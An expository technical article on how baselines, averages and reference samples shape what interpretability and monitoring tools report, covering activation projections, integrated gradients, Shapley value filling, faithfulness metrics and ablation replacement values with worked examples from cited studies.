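# Reference distributions in interpretability and monitoring tools: how baselines, averages and training sets shape what the tools report

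## What a reference distribution is and where it enters a tool

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its tools attribute an output to parts of the input, identify what an internal quantity represents, or remove a component to see how the network's behaviour changes. Monitors are related tools that check a model in use and raise an alarm when something looks harmful. Nearly all of these tools compare the case at hand with a blank input, an average, a sample of other text or a collection of labelled examples, and report some kind of difference. A tool's *reference distribution* is the set of inputs or activations with which it compares the case it is explaining or judging.

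Medical laboratories also use reference distributions, and they print a reference range next to each result. A creatinine reading means little without this range, which usually covers the middle 95% of values in healthy people. One healthy person in twenty therefore falls outside it by definition, and a range based on one population can mislead when applied to another. In interpretability, the equivalent is often a default in the code, and the write-up includes only the result.

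### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at one layer as a sum:

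new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written to it. (The survey leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step, to keep the sum simple.)

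An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 8,192 entries and the model has 80 layers, according to *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026). A thousand-token conversation therefore produces 80,000 residual-stream vectors, or about 655 million numbers. That is too many for a person to read, so tools summarize them.

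A common method treats the 8,192 numbers as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions and looks for a direction in that space, a vector that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction of length one, they multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a single number called the projection. In the standard example, researchers found a direction that makes a model more likely to refuse requests when they add it to the activations and less likely when they remove it. Barez and colleagues point out that this result does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

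Suppose the projection comes out at 4.0. To tell whether that is high, someone has to run the model on other text and see what projections are usual there, so the answer depends on which text they choose.

### Four kinds of text

Pretraining text is the web pages, books, papers and code on which developers first train a model to predict the next token. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026), which uses the same mix, breaks it down as about 76% web crawl, 14% scientific PDFs, 7% code and 0.04% Wikipedia. Because such text is free and plentiful, it is the natural choice for collecting activation statistics in bulk. For example, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses residual-stream activations on 16 million tokens from six domains, which include web crawl, GitHub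 and Wikipedia but no chat corpus.

Chat data differs from pretraining text in format, whatever its subject. After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes, to refuse requests that break their safety policies. The model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so software uses a chat template to turn each conversation into one sequence, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One marks the user's turns with bracketed instruction tags and the other with role names, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

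These tokens contain none of the user's content, but the activations at their positions matter a good deal to safety tools. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the tokens that open the assistant's turn carry a strong signal of whether a conversation is harmful, which a simple linear classifier can detect, while the tokens of the generated answer carry a much weaker one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, estimated that the activations of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct effectively use about 15 dimensions at the control token just before the answer, compared with 40 or more at positions that hold the text of the request. So "we compared it with chat" is an incomplete description without specifying which positions in the chat were used.

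Jailbreak attempts are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. They often wrap a harmful request in role-play, orders not to refuse, or odd phrasing. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) warns that this wrapping can produce its own activation patterns, which a tool may mistake for signs of harm.

Deployment traffic is the requests a model receives in actual use. It is the hardest of the four to characterize, partly because it differs from one company to the next. *State of AI* (2026) found that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, programming and technology make up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude, while the use of Google's models is more varied. The mix of uses for xAI's models shifted sharply at about the time some consumer apps began to offer one of them free, according to the same study. Traffic also varies over the week, and in its June report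 on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) put personal use at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic also reported that a growing share of sessions are long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent, which chat transcripts no longer fully capture.

Outsiders can check little of this. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes researchers who complain that AI companies release only the usage data they want others to see. The usual public substitute is WildChat, a collection of several million conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains that WildChat's makers gave people free access to chatbots in return for consent to record their conversations. These users may not resemble a company's paying customers.

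### Where the reference enters the calculation

A reference can be a single comparison point. Integrated gradients, for example, takes the difference between a model's output on the real input and its output on a baseline input that represents "absence", and divides that difference among the input features. What "absence" means depends on the baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual candidates: all zeros, the average input, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

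The reference is often an average. The Jacobian lens, for example, turns an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains that the lens takes the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to an earlier one and averages it over many prompts and token positions. An average doesn't show which items went into it, and a single unusual item can matter. The tokenizer of Llama-3.1-8B puts a start marker before every text, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the size of the activation at that first position peaks at 310 times the normal level. Leaving out the marker, with the same model and text, raised the gap the paper measures in that model from 24% to 41%.

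An average gives only the centre of a distribution, so tools describe its spread with a covariance matrix, which records how much each activation coordinate varies over a sample and how the coordinates vary together. If Σ is the covariance and *d* a direction of length one, the variance of the projections onto *d* is *d*ᵀΣ*d*, so this one matrix gives the standard deviation along every direction. Reblitz-Richardson uses random directions with the same covariance as real activations to estimate how much a direction and a subspace would overlap by chance.

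Last, the reference can be a set of examples that a developer uses to train a tool or set its threshold. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, learns to separate the harmful examples in its training set from the harmless ones, so its weights implicitly encode the comparison between them. A sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary for describing activations, depends on its training text in much the same way. To set a monitor's threshold, a developer can run it over a sample of harmless traffic and choose the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds. This gives a false positive rate of 1% for traffic like the sample.

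These forms overlap. Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients described in *FRInGe* (2026), draws many baselines from a data distribution and averages the results, so it compares the input with a sample instead of a single point.

### One activation, two references

Take the projection of 4.0 again, with invented figures for the rest. Over a large sample of pretraining text, projections onto the same direction have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over a large sample of chat they have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. To place the activation on either scale, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

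| Reference | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | (4.0 − 2.5) / 0.5 | 3 deviations above average |
| Chat | (4.0 − 4.5) / 1.0 | half a deviation below average |

Both results are true. If the projections follow a bell curve in each sample, only about one pretraining position in 740 scores above 4.0, compared with 69% of chat positions. Pooling equal amounts of the two samples gives a third true result, which is no more neutral than the other two. The pool has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.27, so the activation lies 0.4 standard deviations above the mean.

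Comparing a projection with pretraining text shows whether the position has more of the concept than written language in general. This may be useful to someone trying to learn what the direction represents, and it might reveal that the chat format alone raises the projection. Comparing the projection with chat shows whether the conversation is unusual among conversations, which is what the designer of a monitor needs to know. Mistaking one result for the other causes problems. An alarm set at 3 deviations above the pretraining average would go off at about 0.1% of positions in web pages and books, but at more than two in three positions in chat.

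### Three problems that look alike

Reblitz-Richardson observes that faulty measurements inside a model tend to "return a plausible number instead of an error". A tool with a questionable reference does the same, and you can't tell from the number which of three different things has gone wrong.

Any comparison needs a reference, and the only problem may be that the researcher chose one without saying so when several may be defensible. *Compared to What?* (2026), on how to test whether a small edit to a prompt changes a model's answers, likens this choice to choosing a control condition in an experiment, where the right control depends on the task but there has to be one. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method for crediting input features relies on such assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. In the example above, "3 deviations above average" is incomplete,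 while "3 deviations above its average on pretraining text" is fine. The number was already accurate, so the fix is to add those few words rather than collect more data.

Scores are less reliable when the reference is estimated from too little data. If the chat mean of 4.5 came from 25 independent positions, its standard error would be 1.0/√25, or 0.2, and the activation's score could easily be −0.3 or −0.7. Positions within one conversation resemble each other, so 25 from a single chat would give an even less precise estimate. Covariance is harder to estimate than a mean along one direction. For an 8,192-entry activation, it has about 33.6 million distinct entries, and a sample of fewer than 8,193 positions must leave some directions with no measured variance.

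Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much sampling can change which circuit researchers find. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections identified as responsible for a behaviour. For three small models and three simple language tasks, they redrew the dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the whole discovery procedure each time. Two circuits found this way shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. The average was 79% for new datasets from the same source and 80% for paraphrased prompts, which they tried on two of the three tasks. The choice of examples can therefore be enough to change the result. The paraphrase figure doesn't show that the kind of text hardly matters, because the paraphrases changed the text so little. One of the paraphrased tasks, for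 example, was to supply a year later than the one in the prompt, and rewording such a prompt is a much smaller change than moving from web pages to chat.

The remaining problem arises when someone applies a reference that was right for one distribution to another. Anthropic (2026) encountered it in a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude conversations without reading them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. They first tested their wording on WildChat, where they could read the transcripts. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked well there sorted real Claude conversations into misleading categories. Ten times as much WildChat data would not have fixed this. The solution is to fit or test the tool on text similar to what it will be used on, which is difficult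 when companies keep that text private.

The effect of a small sample is easy to mistake for the effect of a change in distribution, because experiments often vary both at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that encodes which language a prompt is in. One test fitted it on 3,750 mathematics problems and evaluated it on another 3,750 from the same collection. The other fitted it on all 7,500 and evaluated it on 250 problems from a different collection. The paper warns that the difference between the two scores does not isolate the effect of the evaluation text, because the size of the fitting sample also changed. Fitting on the same 3,750 problems in both tests would have ruled out the size of the fitting sample as an explanation.

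## Baselines in methods that credit input features

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the tokens of a text. Each feature's share of the output is its credit, which can be negative. The methods assign credit by comparing the input with a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause do something similar, implicitly comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

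### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. As a measure of the feature's importance, it fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

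Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

credit to feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at between 20 and 300 points on the line. The credits sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

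Take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. Starting from a baseline of (0, 0), x₂ rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The same calculation for both features and two more baselines gives:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 |
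| (0, 3) | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 5 |

Depending on the baseline, the features get equal credit, x₁ gets all of it, or x₂ gets more. Completeness holds in every row, so it is a check on the arithmetic and can't reveal a poor baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, but (0, 0) and (0, 3) both pass that test and give quite different credits.

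With the baseline (0, 3), x₂ gets no credit because its value is the same in the baseline and the input, which makes the first factor in the formula zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. If the baseline sets blood sugar to 0 and a patient's reading is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the patient's predicted risk, although such a reading would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline image gives black pixels no credit, even in a picture of a killer whale, where they can make up most of the animal.

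Much of the appeal of integrated gradients comes from proofs that no other method satisfies certain axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results establish how to divide the difference in output once someone has chosen a baseline, but not which baseline to choose.

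### Shapley credit and missing features

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. When they are used to explain a model, the players are the input features. The features join one at a time in random order, and each one's credit is the average change in the model's output when it joins. A model usually can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the features that haven't joined yet need substitute values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several ways of choosing them.

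The simplest way to fill in missing values when computing Shapley values is to take them from a single baseline. For x₁·x₂, this gives the same credits as integrated gradients for all three baselines in the table. The two methods can disagree on other functions, such as the smaller of x₁ and x₂. At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

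Another way is to draw baselines at random from a dataset, often called the background dataset, and average the credits. If the dataset were the three baselines above, x₁ would get about 3.67 and x₂ would get 2. These sum to 5.67, which is the output of 6 minus the average output over the dataset. This is marginal filling, in which the missing values come from the data regardless of the values already present. The credits also depend on whether a program draws whole rows or draws each feature separately. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common in the data, the average of x₁·x₂ is 0.5 with whole rows and 0.25 with separate draws. The total credit at (1, 1) is therefore 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

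Conditional filling draws the missing values only from cases that match the features already present. If a patient's age is present and is 70, the other values come from 70-year-olds. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data the two features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. Marginal filling gives all of it to x₁. Under conditional filling, setting x₂ to 1 means x₁ must also be 1, so x₂ raises the expected output by 0.5 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a credit of 0.25, half the total, even though the model ignores it.

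### The dispute over conditional and marginal filling

Janzing and colleagues consider that credit a mistake. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, you set it by hand and leave the others alone. Setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, so the remaining inputs should come from their ordinary distribution, as in marginal filling. The argument holds however the features affect each other in the outside world. It was aimed mainly at SHAP, a popular attribution package. In theory, SHAP should use conditional filling, but this is hard to compute, so the code approximated it with marginal filling. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the theory wrong, and they wanted to stop people from changing the code to match the theory.

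Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten available features, but conditional filling also gave credit to the other seven. They also found conditional filling unreliable when few cases match. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing a single feature leaves only that patient in the pool. The feature fixed first then takes all the credit, so on average every feature gets the same amount, whatever the model does. Counting near matches helps, but the credits then depend on how close a match has to be.

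Marginal filling combines values from different cases, so it can produce inputs that couldn't exist, such as a person with a huge waist and a very low body mass index. The model's output for such a person may have little to do with how it treats real people.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither marginal nor conditional filling is right in general. Marginal filling is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional filling is "true to the data" and suits someone using the model to learn about the world. In a model of five-year mortality trained without body mass index, conditional filling still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features in the model. Auditors could use this effect to expose a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute its developers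 left out.

In the first of two tests, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by credit, and reset up to ten of them, in ranked order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result was almost guaranteed. The log odds in their model are a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's marginal credit is its weight times its distance from the mean. Resetting the feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly that amount.

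The other problem was a better test because they knew the right answer. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a sparse model, which uses few genes, conditional filling recovered more of the 40 than marginal filling did. But marginal filling did about as well when they switched to a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing the conditional credits took six hours. So the need for conditional filling depended partly on the type of model.

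The distinction is useful, but it hasn't settled the choice between marginal and conditional filling, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still described as a source of controversy in June 2026. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests marginal filling for sparse models and conditional filling for models with highly correlated inputs. The gene model was sparse and had correlated inputs, so this advice doesn't help with it. For people who know how the features cause each other, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option that counts the effects one feature has through another, which marginal filling leaves out.

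### Attempts to find a better baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues examined the usual alternatives to a black baseline image. A blurred copy of the input looks to a person like missing information, but it gives more credit to fine detail because blurring barely changes smooth areas. An image whose colours are as far as possible from the original's avoids denying pixels credit for matching the baseline, but it contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those pixels get too little credit.

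Averaging over many baselines reduces the last problem. Expected gradients, introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019), averages over baselines drawn from the training data. The credits then sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. The method assumes that the training data is the right comparison, and Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether it only postpones the problem, since someone still has to choose a distribution. For example, the features of a refused loan application would get different credits if the baselines came from all applicants rather than only successful ones. In images, the method often gives too much credit to irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023).

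Other proposals choose a baseline by how the model responds to it. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, observes that a black image is uninformative to people but not necessarily to a model, which may have learned to tell black images from white ones. Tan instead uses gradient ascent to find an input that makes the model's predicted probabilities as even as possible. On artificial tabular data where only certain features determined the label, Tan tried baselines across the whole range of values and compared the resulting credits with the correct ones. The best baselines were close to the input where the model was most uncertain. The evidence from images of handwritten digits is less direct because the correct credits are unknown, so Tan used a vote among several attribution methods in their place.

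An input can leave a model undecided because it contains strong evidence for several classes at once, so it is not necessarily an uninformative baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned of a related problem. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring the score for "elephant" to zero, but the picture is still full of detail that can affect the credits. There are also usually many inputs that leave a model undecided. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) searches the boundary between classes and picks a separate baseline for each input, but tests this only on synthetic data.

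*FRInGe* uses as its reference a prediction that gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C, instead of a reference input. Taking the square root of every probability turns each prediction into a point on a sphere, and the method finds the shortest arc from the model's actual prediction for an image to the reference. It then alters the image in small steps so that the model's prediction follows this arc, and adds up the gradients along the way.

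This removes the need to choose between black, blur and noise, but the final altered image still serves as a baseline. It differs from one input to the next and depends on limits on step size and a penalty for speckled changes. The credits sum to the difference in output between the original and that final image, for which the prediction may not be fully even. In tests on six image classifiers, one measure checked whether the sizes of the credits match changes in the model's confidence as pixels are restored. The method beat ten others on this measure for five of the six classifiers. BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that follows a series of blurred copies, did best on the more common measures, which mainly test how the credits rank the pixels. The paper suggests this is because the tests removed pixels by blurring them.

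### One climate map and four baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, make the best case for treating the choice of baseline as an opportunity. Using 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100, they trained a small network to estimate, from a map of one year's temperatures, the global average temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases and the sun, excluding natural fluctuations such as El Niño. It was accurate to about 0.07°C on simulations it had not seen. They then used four baselines to explain the network's estimate of 15.4°C for one simulated map of 2022.

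| Baseline map | Estimate for baseline | Total credit | Where most of the credit went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | The band from 55°S to 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and ocean in the midlatitudes, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | The North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

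Integrated gradients and a Shapley method gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the differences between maps came from the baselines. Each baseline corresponds to a sensible scientific question, such as which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century. With 2025 as the baseline, the tropical Pacific got little credit even though that year had a strong El Niño pattern there, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard it.

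Zero is a very common default, but unlike the other baselines, a map of zeros resembles nothing in the network's training data, and zero degrees Celsius is only the freezing point of water. A researcher who used only that baseline would have missed the importance of the Himalayas. Mamalakis and colleagues note that some attribution methods have a zero baseline built in, often without the user's knowledge. They add that comparing such a method with one that uses another baseline can make a difference in baselines look like a disagreement between methods.

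They think classifiers have less need of several baselines, because the classes already supply the contrast, and that one uninformative baseline should be enough. However, evidence from image classifiers suggests that an uninformative baseline is hard to find.

### Baselines in the tests that rank attribution methods

When methods disagree, researchers often turn to faithfulness metrics, which are meant to measure how well the credits reflect what the model actually does. In the deletion test, a program replaces an image's pixels with some filler, beginning with those that got the most credit, and records the model's score for the class at each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. The insertion test begins with an image made entirely of filler and restores the most important pixels first. Both tests need a filler, so they have a baseline of their own. (Researchers face the same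 choice when they replace a model's internal components instead of its inputs.)

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the filler matters. They ran both tests with 11 fillers, including zeros, random noise, average colours and shuffled pixels, on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The explanations came from many attribution methods, with more than 15 in the first deletion experiment. The deletion rankings changed so much with the filler that someone could make a favoured method win by choosing the right one. Deletion rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, tested with nine fillers and 6,000 explanations.

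Picard and colleagues prove that the instability occurs even in linear models, so it doesn't depend on the complexity of neural networks. Suppose the output is x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (10, 1). Replacing x₁ with zero changes the output by 10, and replacing x₂ with zero changes it by 3, so x₁ should come first. If the filler instead adds the same amount of noise to either feature, the effect of x₂ is three times as large and x₂ should come first, so no single ranking is best for both fillers.

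Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50 because about 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still out-of-distribution, meaning very unlike the model's training images. This is a flaw, since the test mostly rewarded methods for quickly making the images more like the training images. The deletion score built up mostly on images close to normal. Subtracting one score from the other, as proposed earlier, didn't produce stable rankings either.

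Picard and colleagues wanted a filler that removes information while keeping the image similar to the model's usual inputs. Existing fillers that did better at one did worse at the other, and ResNet50 confidently predicted a particular class for some images made entirely of filler. Using a generative model to paint in a plausible replacement has a different problem. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, deleting the snow is likely to make the generative model paint more snow in its place. Picard and colleagues' own filler is an image optimized to bring the activations just before the classifier's last layer to zero, which is another definition of absence. It balanced the two goals better, but it has to be made separately for each model.

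These results make it hard to say which of the remedies above is best, because BlurIG and marginal filling each won on tests that used the same reference as the method. BlurIG led in tests that used blur as the filler, and marginal filling won on the loan data in a test that reset features to their averages.

### Is the baseline just part of the question?

This dependence on the baseline is arguably not a problem, because every explanation is a contrast. "Why 15.4°C and not 14.1°C?" has a different answer from "why 15.4°C and not 18°C?" Sundararajan and Najmi use this to give a rejected loan applicant useful advice. Their baseline has the applicant's own age and other fixed characteristics, so those features get no credit and all of it goes to things the applicant could change.

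The reply is right about cases like these, where someone chose the contrast and would want to know the answer. With a default baseline, the user may not know that the method is making a comparison. Naming the baseline also doesn't help much if the model's behaviour there is arbitrary. The network had never seen a planet at zero degrees everywhere, so its outputs along the line from that baseline to the real map are extrapolations, even though anyone can understand the comparison.

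The reply also doesn't cover errors of estimation or interpretation. The equal credits that Sundararajan and Najmi describe when no two patients match come from a shortage of data and would change with more of it. Someone who reads conditional credit as evidence that a model uses a feature is mistaken, even if the credit is a correct answer to a question about the data. Faithfulness metrics are the hardest case for the reply, because people use them to find out which method best describes a model and expect an answer that doesn't depend on the colour of the filler.

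The same issues are more acute for text, because there is no obvious blank sentence. For language networks, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline that replaces the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the input, with zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so they treat zero as the limiting case of an unimportant word. For a translation model, they zeroed the embeddings of every token except the start and end markers.

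The choice of which tokens to zero would matter a good deal for a chat model that has refused a request. If the baseline keeps the chat template's control tokens and zeroes only the user's words, the control tokens get exactly zero credit for the refusal, however much the model relies on them, because they are identical in the baseline and the input. If the baseline zeroes everything, the control tokens can get credit, but the input is then compared with something that isn't a conversation. A harmless request of the same length in the same template would be a more meaningful baseline. The credits would then show which of the changed words account for the difference between the two outputs, but would not show how much the words shared by both requests matter.

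## Replacement values when parts of a model are removed

Researchers often study part of a network by ablation, which means removing the part and measuring what changes. The part may be an MLP, a whole layer, or an attention head, which is one of several units that make up a layer's attention step. As with deleted pixels, the researcher has to put something in the part's place.

Suppose a component writes about 10 to the residual stream on every input, and the later layers adapted to that during training. If a researcher replaces this output with zero, the model breaks and the component looks essential. If the researcher instead fixes the output at exactly 10, nothing changes and the component looks useless. Both results are correct, because the model depends on the value being there, but the value carries no information about the input.

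### What goes in the component's place

Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompts are unfinished sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Anna gave the ball to", which GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, continues with "Tom". A counterfactual version replaces the names with three unrelated ones and keeps the other words, so no name is the right answer.

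Let A(x) be the component's output on a prompt x, D the dataset, x′ a random prompt from D, and π(x) the counterfactual version of x. Each method runs the model on x with the component's output set to some value *a*:

| Replacement | Value of *a* | What "without this component" means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component writes nothing |
| Mean | Average of A(x′) over D | It writes one typical value on every prompt |
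| Resample | A(x′) for one random x′ | It responds to an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | It responds to the same prompt without the key detail |
| Counterfactual mean | Average of A(π(x′)) over D | It writes its typical value for prompts without the key detail |
| Noise | A(x) + random noise | It writes a blurred version of its usual output |
| Optimal | The constant that minimises average loss over D | It writes whichever fixed value does the least harm |

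Zero is the only replacement value that can be chosen without data. If a component always writes about 10, the mean, resampled and counterfactual values are also about 10, so the model keeps working with any of them. The values differ if a component writes 0 on half the prompts and 20 on the other half. The mean is then 10, which the component never writes. Resampling always gives 0 or 20, which the component does write, but the value is wrong for the prompt half the time.

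### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement value can damage a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. In their example, a classifier relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the component's value for the other input, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

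To measure the effect of deletion alone, Li and Janson look for the constant that brings the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. They search by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average than the best constant, because the average loss over several values can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. If the later computation were linear and the loss were squared error, the best constant would be the mean, so mean ablation is a reasonable approximation where the rest of the model is close to linear.

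They compared six replacements on the 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, removing one at a time on IOI prompts:

| Replacement | Average added loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. The ranking from zero ablation was the least similar to the ranking from the counterfactual method, which researchers have to design by hand for each task.

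Li and Janson then searched for circuits by keeping a small set of connections between components and replacing the rest. With 1,000 connections on IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. They also reassessed two circuits that other researchers had mapped by hand, one for IOI and one for a task about completing years. Under the other replacements, automated search found circuits with fewer connections and 70–85% less loss than the hand-made ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% and 42% less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made good hand-made circuits look bad.

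The low losses are weak evidence for the method, since it chooses the constant to make the loss low. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation and with the hand-made circuits is stronger evidence. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant could bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. The method also still depends on a reference distribution, because the best constant for IOI prompts may work poorly on other text.

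The choice of replacement value can also affect where a fact appears to be stored. To locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, researchers hide the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", and check which layers can restore the right answer. When Li and Janson hid the subject with noise, the best group of five attention layers restored 20% of the lost probability at the last token. When they used an optimal constant instead, the best group restored 43%. The average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7% with noise to under 2% with the constant.

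### What the replacement leaves in place

Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the dataset, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection doesn't count. Earlier researchers had judged three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the algorithms used or approximated resampling, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the resampling circuit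 instead, all three performed perfectly.

For the IOI task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation when the circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. Mean ablation is better suited to studying how the model picks the name, taking that first prediction as given.

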